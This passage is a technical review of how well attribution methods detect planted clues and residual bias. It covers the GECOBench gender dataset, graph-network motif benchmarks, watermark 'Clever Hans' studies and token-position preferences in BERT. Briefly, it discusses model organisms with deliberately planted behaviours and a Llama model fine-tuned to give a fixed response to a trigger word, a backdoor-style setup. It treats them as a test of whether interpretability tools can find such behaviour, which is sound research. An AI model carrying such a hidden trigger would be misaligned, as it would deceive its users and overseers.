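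Planted clues mainly test whether a method misses something important. In a search for residual bias, the clue corresponds to "kitchen", the word an auditor hopes to find. A method that overlooks a word that every decision depends on is unlikely to find a stereotype that shifts only a few decisions. Finding the clue is less informative, because a planted clue is much easier to find than a leftover stereotype. "#0" is a single unfamiliar token that always determines the label, and the model learns it during fine-tuning. A leftover stereotype may be spread over hundreds of ordinary words, each with a small effect, and the model learned it in pre-training.

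Recent work on model organisms, which are language models with deliberately planted behaviours, suggests that this difference matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual practice of adding a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model with more realistic training that integrates the behaviour. The integrated behaviours were often harder to find with interpretability tools. How easily the tools found a behaviour varied greatly, even after controlling for how strongly the model expressed it. The study covered a broader class of tools than attribution methods, but a clue added in fine-tuning may well make attribution methods seem more effective than they are in the same way.

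### Tests on newer language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used less artificial clues. They replaced some actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. They measured the model's reliance on these names by how much its accuracy fell when a review contained the actor associated with the opposite sentiment.

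Very few examples were enough to create the shortcut. With the planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the negative actor replaced the original one. On negative reviews, the positive actor lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. Even an imperfect association lowered accuracy, by 4 points when each name was in only 0.1% of the reviews and 20% of its appearances were in the opposite class.

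Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could separate the planted name from a random one. LIME did this better than integrated gradients, and their own method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to the words, did about as well as LIME or better. The comparison favours their method because they designed it after studying how the same kind of model processed the same kind of clue. But they also tested the heads directly by switching them off, which cut the average fall in accuracy from 30 points to 6. This is good evidence that the shortcut depends on these heads.

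Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They made two versions and optimised one to respond more reliably, which weakened its other abilities more. The table gives a ratio for how much of the attribution fell on the trigger.

| Method | Less reliable trigger | More reliable trigger |
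|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order on both models. Integrated gradients barely detected a trigger that occlusion identified perfectly. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the points on its straight path fall between real words and match no actual text. The result raises concern about GECOBench's finding that integrated gradients was among the best methods. However, Llama generates text while BERT classifies it, and Bastings and colleagues had already found that a method's performance on one kind of network poorly predicts its performance on another.

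In all these tests the researchers knew which word to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tests a harder case, in which the user does not know the shortcut.

### Planting a known amount of bias

To use attribution correctness as a measure of bias, one would need to know that it falls as bias rises. That calls for a series of models with the same architecture and different, known amounts of bias. An invented example shows what the result might look like if the attribution method were perfectly faithful. Suppose that a classifier calculates

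$$F = 5p + bk$$

where $p$ is +1 for "She" and −1 for "He", and $k$ is 1 if the sentence contains "kitchen". The probability it gives to "female" is $1/(1+e^{-F})$, and $b$ is the size of the stereotype. Input-times-gradient gives the pronoun a score of size 5 and "kitchen" a score of $b$, so mass accuracy is $5/(5+b)$. The last column compares the classifier's confidence in the right answer for "She cooks in the kitchen" and "He cooks in the kitchen".

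| Planted bias $b$ | Accuracy (%) | Mass accuracy | Difference in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.71 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.56 | 26.9 |

Mass accuracy falls steadily here, and it falls fastest while the effect on confidence is still small. In a real network, errors in the attribution method could hide this pattern or produce a similar one in a model with no bias.

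Zhou and colleagues ran an early version of such a series on images by varying $r$ from 0.5 to 1. As $r$ rises, the birds become more informative, so a network can rely less on the clue. Using Shapley values calculated from accuracy, they derived that the clue should receive at least $1.5 - r$ of the attribution for a perfect classifier, which is all of it at $r = 0.5$ and at least half at $r = 1$. SHAP's attribution to the clue fell as expected for watermarks but not for the other four kinds of clue. The bound is also loose, because at $r = 1$ a network might use only the clue, and nobody measured how much each network used it.

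*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did measure reliance. The researchers planted a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, in 0% to 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trained a classifier at each level. They measured reliance as the difference between a classifier's accuracy on images without blocks and on images with them. The study's attributions score concepts such as "smiling" instead of pixels. As a classifier comes to depend on the block, its scores for real concepts should shrink.

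For most methods, the scores did not shrink reliably as reliance grew. A correlation of 1 would mean that they fell exactly in step with that growth. TCAV, a widely used method that tests how sensitive the output is to a concept's direction inside the network, had a correlation of 0.27 on photographs of faces and −0.42 on everyday scenes, neither of which was statistically significant. For three versions of another method, PCBM, the correlations either changed sign between the two datasets or were negative on both. The researchers' own method, which hides the concept in the image and records the change in output, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82.

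Of these studies, this one comes closest to including the control that a bias test needs, and its results are mostly discouraging. Accuracy is also a problem, because at the highest levels the classifiers had learned little about faces or scenes. Their concept scores could have fallen for that reason as easily as because they relied on the block. The coloured block also has nothing to do with social groups, and the classifiers learned it while training on the task itself.

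Lee and colleagues ran a simpler comparison on images, with just two levels of bias. They trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds, where either every shape was equally common on every background or some pairings were more common than others. For a convolutional network, the share of integrated gradients that fell on the shape dropped from 0.95 with balanced backgrounds to 0.53 with unbalanced ones. For a vision transformer, which uses attention layers as BERT does, it dropped from 0.68 to 0.49. Correctness fell in both networks when the experimenters planted a bias, but the unbiased transformer scored closer to the biased convolutional network than to the unbiased one. Anyone using such a score would therefore have to calibrate it separately for each architecture.

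*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), a related study with coloured digits, reports a score that stayed below 0.7 for every concept in models known to be unbiased, even when the audit data were biased. Such a threshold protects against false alarms, but GECOBench has none for mass accuracy.

For text, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested attribution methods on models that had nothing to learn. They fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels, and the models performed at chance. All six methods still gave systematically higher scores to certain positions or tokens. If attributions reflected only what a model had learned about the task, the top-scoring token would have been equally likely to be in any position. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start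 of the sequence, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Some of this may come from pre-training and some from the methods. Either way, a calibration has to establish how far below 1 mass accuracy falls when there is no stereotype.

No study appears to have run the full test for a social bias in a text classifier. Eshuijs and colleagues varied the strength of a planted association and measured its effect on accuracy, but they did not report whether attribution scores grew in proportion to that effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in language models' clinical reasoning and had an AI agent audit them. They found that the training recipe affected how well the audit recovered the bias, so a calibration based on one way of planting a bias might not hold for another.

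Wilming and colleagues proposed comparing two models that differ only in a planted association. The full test would extend this comparison to a series of models. Researchers would pre-train copies of a BERT-sized model on text in which "kitchen" occurs with "she" in 50%, 60% and so on up to 100% of cases, then fine-tune each copy on GECO. Fine-tuning might erase some of the association, so they would need to measure what remained by deleting "kitchen" or replacing it with a neutral word and recording the change in confidence. Mass accuracy should fall as this change grows. A second series, with an equally strong association between two words unrelated to gender, would show whether the fall was specific to the gender stereotype or would follow any change to the pre-training text.

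## When the constructed ground truth is wrong about the model

Researchers who edit sentences or plant clues know how their classes differ, but not necessarily how a classifier tells them apart. GECO's annotators chose which words to change before anyone trained a classifier, so their marks cannot reflect how a particular classifier solves the task. The classifier may need only some of the marked words, recognise one class by the absence of words from the others, or use a clue that nobody marked. Any of these can lower the correctness score of a faithful attribution method, even if the classifier has no leftover stereotypes.

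### Graph networks that take another route

The problem is well documented for graph networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules. In a typical benchmark, researchers attach a small pattern, called a motif, to a larger graph, and the network has to recognise it. The motif is the ground truth, and a common one is the "house", a square with a triangle on top.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that the network may not use the motif as the benchmark assumes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three of the pitfalls they identify. One is the bias term, a constant the network adds to its output regardless of input, which is unrelated to social bias. If one class contains motif A and the other motif B, the network can predict the first class by default and switch only when it detects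 motif B. It can then classify correctly without using motif A, so a faithful attribution method need not highlight that motif.

*DT+GNN* (2022) describes an actual case in a graph network built from decision trees so that people can read its rules. The network had to distinguish houses from cycles (rings of nodes), but it learned only what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations were correct for houses and incorrect for cycles.

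Redundant evidence is another pitfall, because a network may need only part of the motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle inside a house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, as did the whole house. On a different task, the network in *DT+GNN* recognised members of a cycle by checking for neighbours with exactly two links, without tracing the cycle.

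The remaining pitfall is that a trivial explanation can score well. If a node's nearest neighbours happen to form the motif, a method that always highlights nearest neighbours will match it without examining the network. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the network may be a weak predictor with an entirely different rationale, in which case its explanations should not be judged against the motif.

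Agreement with the ground truth can also hide a bias. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, created 3,000 graphs for each of two settings. In the first, every motif was equally likely to be attached to each type of background graph, while in the second, motif and background were correlated, so a network could learn to use the background. PGExplainer, a popular explanation method, gave similar results for the networks trained in the two settings, mostly highlighting the motif in both. If the second network did rely on the background, as Zhao et al. intended, a correctness score would not have revealed the bias.

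Faber and colleagues propose better artificial tasks as the remedy. They released three, which involve infections, communities and negative evidence (evidence against a class). *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* keeps the existing tasks but replaces the ground truth. For each trained network and class, it searches for the most compact motif that produces the right prediction. *GInX-Eval* checks the ground truth by removing links and retraining the network to see how informative they were. But a retrained network may solve the task differently from the original, so this test is better evidence of which links a network could use than of which ones the original used.

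Redundant evidence is the least worrying of these problems for GECO, because Wilming and colleagues chose mass accuracy for its leniency towards a classifier that uses only some of the marked words.

The bias term is a greater concern, because a classifier could treat non-binary as the default for any sentence without "he" or "she". Scoring each class separately would help detect this. Such a default should lower correctness mainly in the non-binary class, while a general reliance on words like "kitchen" should lower it in all three.

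A method could also score well on GECO by always highlighting the first word, because the subject often opens the sentence, as it does in all the paper's examples. This is plausible, since the plain gradient tended to highlight the start of a sequence in Kamp and colleagues' tests. Such a method would easily beat random noise, so a baseline that puts all its attribution on the first word would be a better test.

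### Checking GECO's labels

*Position* (2026) argues that every ground truth is a human construction, and that researchers should discuss the choices behind it, which often go unreported. In GECO, the choice with the most obvious consequences is how verbs are handled. "She touches" and "He touches" become "They touch" in the non-binary version, so the verb form alone shows whether a sentence is non-binary. A classifier that used only the verb would get every non-binary sentence right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 67%, compared with 33% from guessing. Wilming and colleagues kept only sentences whose main verb is in the third person singular, so this should affect most of the dataset. Yet they describe the altered pronouns as "the only words associated with the prediction target".

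By their own definition, the verb should be marked in all three versions. In the one labelled sentence they print, "Paul loves his dog", "Paul" and "his" are marked but "loves" is not. This does not settle the question, because the example comes from a description of an older, two-gender version of the files. That description allows only the labels "female" and "male", and it lists 2,576 training sentences and 644 test sentences, exactly two for each of the 1,610 base sentences. The verb never changed in that version, so leaving "loves" unmarked was correct.

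If the annotators carried the old marks over to the new version, any attribution to the verb counts as an error and mass accuracy is too low. If they marked the verbs, the labels are correct, but noise gets a higher mass accuracy. For example, in "She touches the heart of her Aunt", the mass accuracy of uniform scores on the subject-only data would rise from 2/7 to 3/7.

An outdated file description doesn't change any score by itself, but the paper's formulas also assume two classes, which matters for the ceiling, the covariance between a word and the label. Covariance requires the label to be a single number. Suppose female is 0 and male is 1, as in the file description, and non-binary is 2. "He" then occurs only in the male class, whose number equals the average, so its covariance with the label on the all-words data is exactly zero, although it identifies the class perfectly. Wilming and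 colleagues report high correlations for both "he" and "she", so they must have coded the labels differently or made that calculation on two-gender data, and anyone who reproduces the ceiling needs to know which.

Defining importance one word at a time leaves context words like "aunt" unmarked. This lowers the score, mainly on the subject-only data, of a classifier that uses those words well.

It is also unclear what counts as one feature. In "She greets her aunt and her daughter", GECO's rules exclude the second "her" because it refers to the aunt. But the word "her" is associated with the female label throughout the dataset, so by the literal definition both occurrences should be marked. A method that highlighted both would satisfy the definition but lose part of its score.

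The annotators reviewed every sentence and settled disagreements by discussion. Wilming and colleagues did not measure how often the annotators initially agreed, on the grounds that the replacements are deterministic. That is true of changing "she" to "he", but deciding whether a particular "his" refers to the subject takes judgement.

Annotation errors can raise or lower the score. If the annotators changed a word but forgot to mark it, the score falls because attribution to a real clue counts as a mistake, while marking a word they did not change raises the score. If they overlooked a gendered word, leaving it unmarked is technically right because it is the same in every version, but the word can still confuse the classifier and receive attribution. The initial agreement rate would indicate how common hard cases are, but not whether the errors raise or lower the score.

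The slight imbalance in the subject-only data is probably less serious than it looks. Gendered terms occur alongside other words about 20% more often in the male sentences than in the non-binary ones (shares of 0.36 and 0.30). But this does not make "kitchen" informative, because every sentence appears in all three versions.

It could still shift the scores a little. To the extent that it comes from labelling errors, the effect depends on the error, as above. Gendered words that refer to other people are possible suppressors, so they would tend to lower the score. If male sentences contain more marked words than non-binary ones, noise will score higher on them, which would make their attributions look slightly more correct.

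### Asking people which words matter

For some tasks, researchers cannot build the right answer into the data and have to ask people for it. In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) trained BERT to recognise short texts that express a gender stereotype. For each text that BERT correctly identified, three crowd workers then highlighted the words that made them see a stereotype.

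All three annotators agreed on words in only 540 of the 1,371 usable texts, although at least two agreed in 1,328. Four obvious words, "woman", "men", "man" and "male", made up about 84% of the unanimous choices by frequency. Words like "care" and "home" are among the most common choices of two out of three annotators but not among the most common unanimous ones. Requiring all three to agree would make the ground truth more reliable, but it would remove many of the words that an auditor most wants to find.

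Jeyaraj and Delany compared sets of words using the Jaccard index, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The words that scored highest under each attribution method overlapped by between 32% (LIME) and 38% (attention) with the words that at least two annotators had chosen. The top words from SHAP, integrated gradients and attention overlapped with one another by 93% to 96%.

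These three methods also selected more words per text than LIME did, while people selected the fewest. Two sets that each contain most of a short text will overlap heavily regardless of how good the scores are, so the overlap is weak evidence that the methods found what the classifier uses and that people look for something else. The finding that the methods rarely picked out "he", "she" or "her" needs similar caution. Jeyaraj and Delany ignored the scores of stopwords, the very common words that researchers often filter out, and standard stopword lists include these pronouns.

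How closely attributions match human annotations is also a poor guide to how well a classifier works. On film reviews, the sentiment classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87 to 0.88, but no attribution method had more than 12% overlap with the words annotators marked. On hate speech, the classifier scored slightly lower, at 0.81 to 0.82, but the overlap was 44% to 65%. Jeyaraj and Delany suggest that the overlap was higher because hate speech contains stronger marker words.

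Wilming and colleagues object to human rationales because they need not match the statistical associations in the data and can introduce the annotators' cognitive biases. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), Ju, Zhang and colleagues object instead that a model's decision process differs from a person's. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, and it was right 65.7% of the time. When they deleted the questions, it gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

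A person could hardly answer without the question, so annotators would probably mark it as essential. A faithful attribution method might then look wrong for giving it a low score. The experiment shows that human labels can be a poor guide to which parts of the input a model needs. It does not show that the model ignored the questions, since more than a third of its answers changed.

That objection applies less strongly to GECO. On the all-words data, a classifier cannot reach 99% accuracy without using the changed words, whatever people think of them. For stereotype detection, however, human judgement may be the best standard, because what counts as a stereotype depends partly on what people recognise as one. Human labels can then be used to test whether a classifier responds to the same words as people do, but not to determine whether the classifier or the attribution method is responsible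 for a mismatch.

### Testing the model directly has its own traps

Erasure and similar tests, which alter the words an attribution method scores highest, need no ground truth labels. Ju and colleagues argue that such a test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar two methods are instead of how faithful either one is. They compared three methods on a BERT classifier of film reviews. Leave-one-out, a form of occlusion, deletes each word in turn. Marg replaces each word with words that BERT considers likely in its place. HEDGE scores groups of words by blanking out the rest of the sentence. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted class after altering the highest-scoring 20% of words. A larger fall is meant to indicate a better method.

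| Method | Test deletes the words | Test replaces the words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 |

Leave-one-out ranked first on the test that deletes words, and Marg ranked first on the one that replaces them. HEDGE ranked last on both, but it ranked first when Ju and colleagues used a test that blanks out the unimportant words instead.

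This is a strong argument against ranking attribution methods by a single test of this kind, but a weaker one against using alterations to measure how much a classifier relies on a particular word. If changing "kitchen" to "room" lowers the classifier's confidence by five points, that drop is a fact about the classifier and doesn't depend on any attribution method. It may still depend on the replacement word, so a careful tester would try several and report the range.

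Ju and colleagues also criticise tests that call a method unreliable when its scores change between similar sentences, because the classifier's own reasoning may have changed. To show this, they built a rationale model, which bases its decision only on the words it has selected. They then searched for small rewordings that kept the meaning and the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. Altering up to 10% of the words, they found a rewording that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the film review sentences. Altering up to 20% raised this to 50.5%. These are worst cases, since they come from a deliberate search.

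The same doubt applies to differences between the scores for "She" and "He" on GECO, because the classifier may really treat the two versions of a sentence differently.

### When a label error cancels

Constructed labels have one more defence. If Wilming and colleagues apply the same faulty marks to every classifier, the fault may not affect the comparison between them. Let $\mathrm{MA}^*$ be the mass accuracy with correct marks, and let $u$ be the share of attribution on informative words that should have had a mark but did not. The reported score is then $\mathrm{MA} = \mathrm{MA}^* - u$, and for two classifiers A and B the difference is

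$$\mathrm{MA}_A - \mathrm{MA}_B = (\mathrm{MA}^*_A - \mathrm{MA}^*_B) - (u_A - u_B)$$

The error disappears only if $u_A = u_B$, that is, if both classifiers give the same share of attribution to the unmarked words. Using the same sentences and marks for both does not guarantee this. The invented scores below are for three classifiers on a sentence whose verb should have been marked.

| Classifier | Pronouns | Verb | Other words | Mass accuracy, verb marked | Mass accuracy, verb unmarked |
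|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A and B score equally well when the correct words are marked. If the verb is left unmarked, B scores as badly as C, which puts half its attribution on words that carry no information.

Relative mass accuracy is a ratio, so it changes even when an error lowers both classifiers' scores by the same amount. Suppose the correct scores are 0.60 for a trained classifier and 0.30 for the baseline, a ratio of 2.0. If each loses 0.10 to unmarked verbs, the scores become 0.50 and 0.20. The difference is still 0.30, but the ratio rises to 2.5. The ratio would stay the same only if both classifiers lost the same proportion of their scores.

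If the verbs in GECO are unmarked, the resulting errors may well differ between classifiers. BERT's pre-trained embeddings can already distinguish "touches" from "touch", as well as the forms of many verbs that are rare in GECO. A classifier with retrained embeddings has to learn the distinction from training versions of 1,288 base sentences. If a verb appears only in the test data, its new embedding is still random and the classifier cannot make much use of it. Pronouns are a far easier clue because they are so common. Classifiers that keep more of their pre-training might therefore put more attribution on verbs and score lower, which would look just like residual bias.

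Unmarked verbs cannot fully explain the GECOBench results. The verbs did not change in the 2024 version, which had only male and female sentences, yet classifiers with retrained or fine-tuned embeddings still had more correct attributions on the all-words data. But unmarked verbs could have widened the gap in the three-gender version, or made the pattern look more regular than it is.

Scoring only the male and female sentences would not remove the problem, because a classifier trained on three classes can still use "touches" to rule out the non-binary class. A simpler check is to mark the verbs as part of the ground truth and recalculate mass accuracy from the existing attributions, which requires no new training. If the gap between the classifiers shrinks by more than the change in the random-noise score can explain, some of the apparent bias was correct use of grammar.

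## Watermarked photographs: attributions that follow visible structure

The best-known success of attribution audits is the discovery of a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) described it in *Analyzing Classifiers*, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made it the first example in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. In *Feature salience*, a controlled re-test from February 2026, Clark and colleagues found that attribution methods highlight a watermark almost as strongly when it does not help predict the class. Attribution methods for text also tend to highlight certain tokens and positions, which could change a classifier's mass accuracy without any change in its bias.

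### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Both earlier papers compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image and applies a linear model to the summary. The other is a deep network, pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. They found horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. But LRP gave its highest scores to the horse and rider for the network, and to a copyright tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which the benchmark's makers had not noticed.

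Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the photographs. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse in a picture after they removed the tag, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car after they added the tag. The attributions showed the researchers what to edit, and the changes in the classifier's output are the evidence that it used the tag.

They call such behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They argue for audits because test accuracy cannot distinguish such a strategy from a valid one when the test photographs contain the same accidental clues as the training photographs. A classifier that depends on those clues is likely to fail in use. For example, the Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats largely by the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land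 an aeroplane. Bach and colleagues recommend using attributions while collecting data and choosing between models, so that developers can correct the dataset or pick another classifier.

Inspecting thousands of attribution maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method that sorts the maps into clusters. It revealed four strategies for recognising horses: detecting the horse and rider, the hurdles at riding events, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide ones. It also revealed a flaw in the deep network that manual inspection had missed. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

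The deep network did not use the copyright tag, which Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute partly to its pre-training. ImageNet has categories for zebras and sorrel horses, so the network already had features for recognising horses and could rely less on the tag. If they are right, features kept from pre-training can also protect a network from learning a shortcut.

### The re-test with cats and dogs

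Clark and colleagues asked whether attributions would highlight a watermark only if the classifier had learned to associate it with a class. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of the photographs in each class had it. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three.

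The table gives each network's AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it no longer indicated the class. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three test sets.

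Clark and colleagues then made a version of every test image with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. They dropped the signs of the scores and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average score of the pixels in the watermark}}{\text{average score of all pixels}}$$

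The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the image, so an RIW of 2 means the watermark receives 24% of the attribution. These are the averages for cat photographs with the watermark. The averages for dog photographs were slightly lower but followed the same pattern.

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Training without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
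| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge filter, which does not use the network, gave the watermark a score of 1.79. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

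Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond mainly to visually prominent (salient) features of the test image and only slightly to what the network has learned. They want researchers to re-examine earlier successes in which the informative feature also stood out. These include benchmarks with artificial brain lesions, where bright lesions could make attributions look more correct than they are.

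### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

A repeat of the experiment inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 represented the brightest value and 1 the darkest, to find out what makes a watermark stand out to an attribution method. The inverted pictures contain the same information, and the networks performed almost the same as before. On confounded data, for example, the AUROC was again 0.92, and it fell to 0.78 on balanced data.

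The attributions changed a great deal. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now scored the watermark area lower with the watermark than without it, under every kind of training. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still scored the area higher with the watermark.

For methods that compare the input with a baseline of zeros, large input values relative to the baseline seem to cause the reversal, since the watermark is equally visible in either encoding. Suppose a bright pixel with value 0.9 contributes $wx$ to a network's output. Its score is $0.9w$. In the inverted encoding, the same pixel has value 0.1, and an equivalent network would use the weight $-w$ and add a constant. The score is then $-0.1w$, nine times smaller in magnitude, although the two networks give the same output for every picture. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, the scores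 would be $(0.9-0.5)w$ and $(0.1-0.5)(-w)$, both equal to $0.4w$.

The lightness experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. Yet regardless of how the network had been trained, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones.

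Unlike the other methods, deconvolution correctly gave lightness extra importance, in both darkened and brightened images, only for the networks that had learned to use it. But it did no better than the others on the watermarks and had produced a grid on brain scans, so this success is not a reason to trust it in general.

### How much of the attribution was faithful?

The networks trained without watermarks still reacted to them. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced data and to 0.85 on confounded data. The fall on confounded data suggests that the watermark pushed their output towards "cat", because most of the watermarks in that test set are on dogs and a push towards "dog" would have raised the AUROC. Some of the attribution to the watermark was therefore faithful, although these networks had not learned a shortcut.

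The networks trained on balanced data are better evidence for Clark and colleagues' argument. The watermark hardly affected these networks' performance, yet integrated gradients still gave it 1.72 times the average importance. A faithful method could produce this result if the network used the watermark as a suppressor, cancelling its effect on the animal underneath. The measure also uses absolute values, so if some watermark pixels contribute +0.3 to the output and others −0.3, it counts 0.6 even though the watermark has no overall effect.

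Keeping the signs of the attribution scores would help separate these cases. Integrated gradients has the completeness property, so its signed scores for the watermark should add up to a clear contribution towards "dog" in the confounded networks and a much smaller one in the balanced networks. Each test image also exists with and without the watermark, so one could compare the attribution with the actual change in the network's output. Clark and colleagues report neither comparison, but their code is public.

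The figure of 2% to 3% also understates the effect of training, because half of the images in that calculation have no watermark. The confounded and balanced networks could hardly differ on those images, and the large gap between images with and without the watermark increases the total variation. For watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark to a cat photograph raised RIW by 1.10 in the confounded networks and by 0.79 in the balanced ones.

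This would still be little help to a developer with only one network and no balanced version to compare it with. Comparing several networks can also mislead, because the watermark received the most attribution in the networks trained without watermarks. Anyone who ranked the three by attribution would have judged the one with no learned association to be the most dependent on the watermark. GECOBench's comparisons between classifiers rely on such a ranking reflecting what the classifiers have learned.

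The original study contains some evidence that salience doesn't fully explain the attributions. LRP highlighted the copyright tag for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the deep network, although both classified the same photographs. The comparison is confounded, since the network received the images at lower resolution and the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. The aeroplane padding is harder to explain by salience, because an edge filter would not respond to a plain blue border.

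Clark and colleagues tested only one type of convolutional network, with the attribution methods at their default settings. Their earlier benchmark, *XAI-TRIS*, found that explanations can differ greatly between architectures, so the result may not carry over to a Fisher vector classifier or to BERT. Clark and colleagues also did not control the information in the animals, which may have received at least as much attribution as the watermark.

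The horse finding still holds, because removing and adding the tag changed the classifier's decisions. But a highlighted watermark alone is not enough to diagnose a shortcut.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the re-test, and earlier experiments gave mixed results. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) planted confounders in chest X-rays and found some evidence in favour of explanation methods. Zhou and colleagues tracked networks during training as the networks came to rely on a planted watermark. SHAP's attribution to the watermark rose fairly consistently with accuracy, as it should have, while most other combinations of method and planted clue showed only weak or noisy trends. However, SHAP's attribution also rose with the watermark's font size, even though every network needed the watermark. This is a problem for auditors, who most need help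 with artefacts that are hard to see. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers apply their attribution methods to networks known to use a particular feature. Given the re-test's results, it may also help to include networks known not to use it.

Some of the researchers behind the horse study have since audited models that learn without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Clever Hans strategies are widespread in these models. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, the team found that CLIP, a model that links images with text, overemphasises writing and faces. Writing is also the kind of high-contrast structure that attracted attribution in the re-test, so it is especially important to confirm the finding about writing by removing the writing and measuring the effect.

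### Preferences for certain words and positions

Attribution methods for text may favour some words over others, even though words have no brightness or edges. In December 2025, Kamp and colleagues measured such preferences by testing BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences with random labels. They used three datasets, each with 8,000 training sequences. One mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third put different punctuation marks in random order.

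They trained ten copies of each model per dataset and applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test sequences, recording only the highest-scoring token each time. They compared the results with an even spread over positions or tokens using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance would be about 0.3 if one position came first in 30% of sequences instead of the expected 5% and the others shared the rest equally. The table gives averages over the six methods.

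| Sequences | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token: BERT | Token: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
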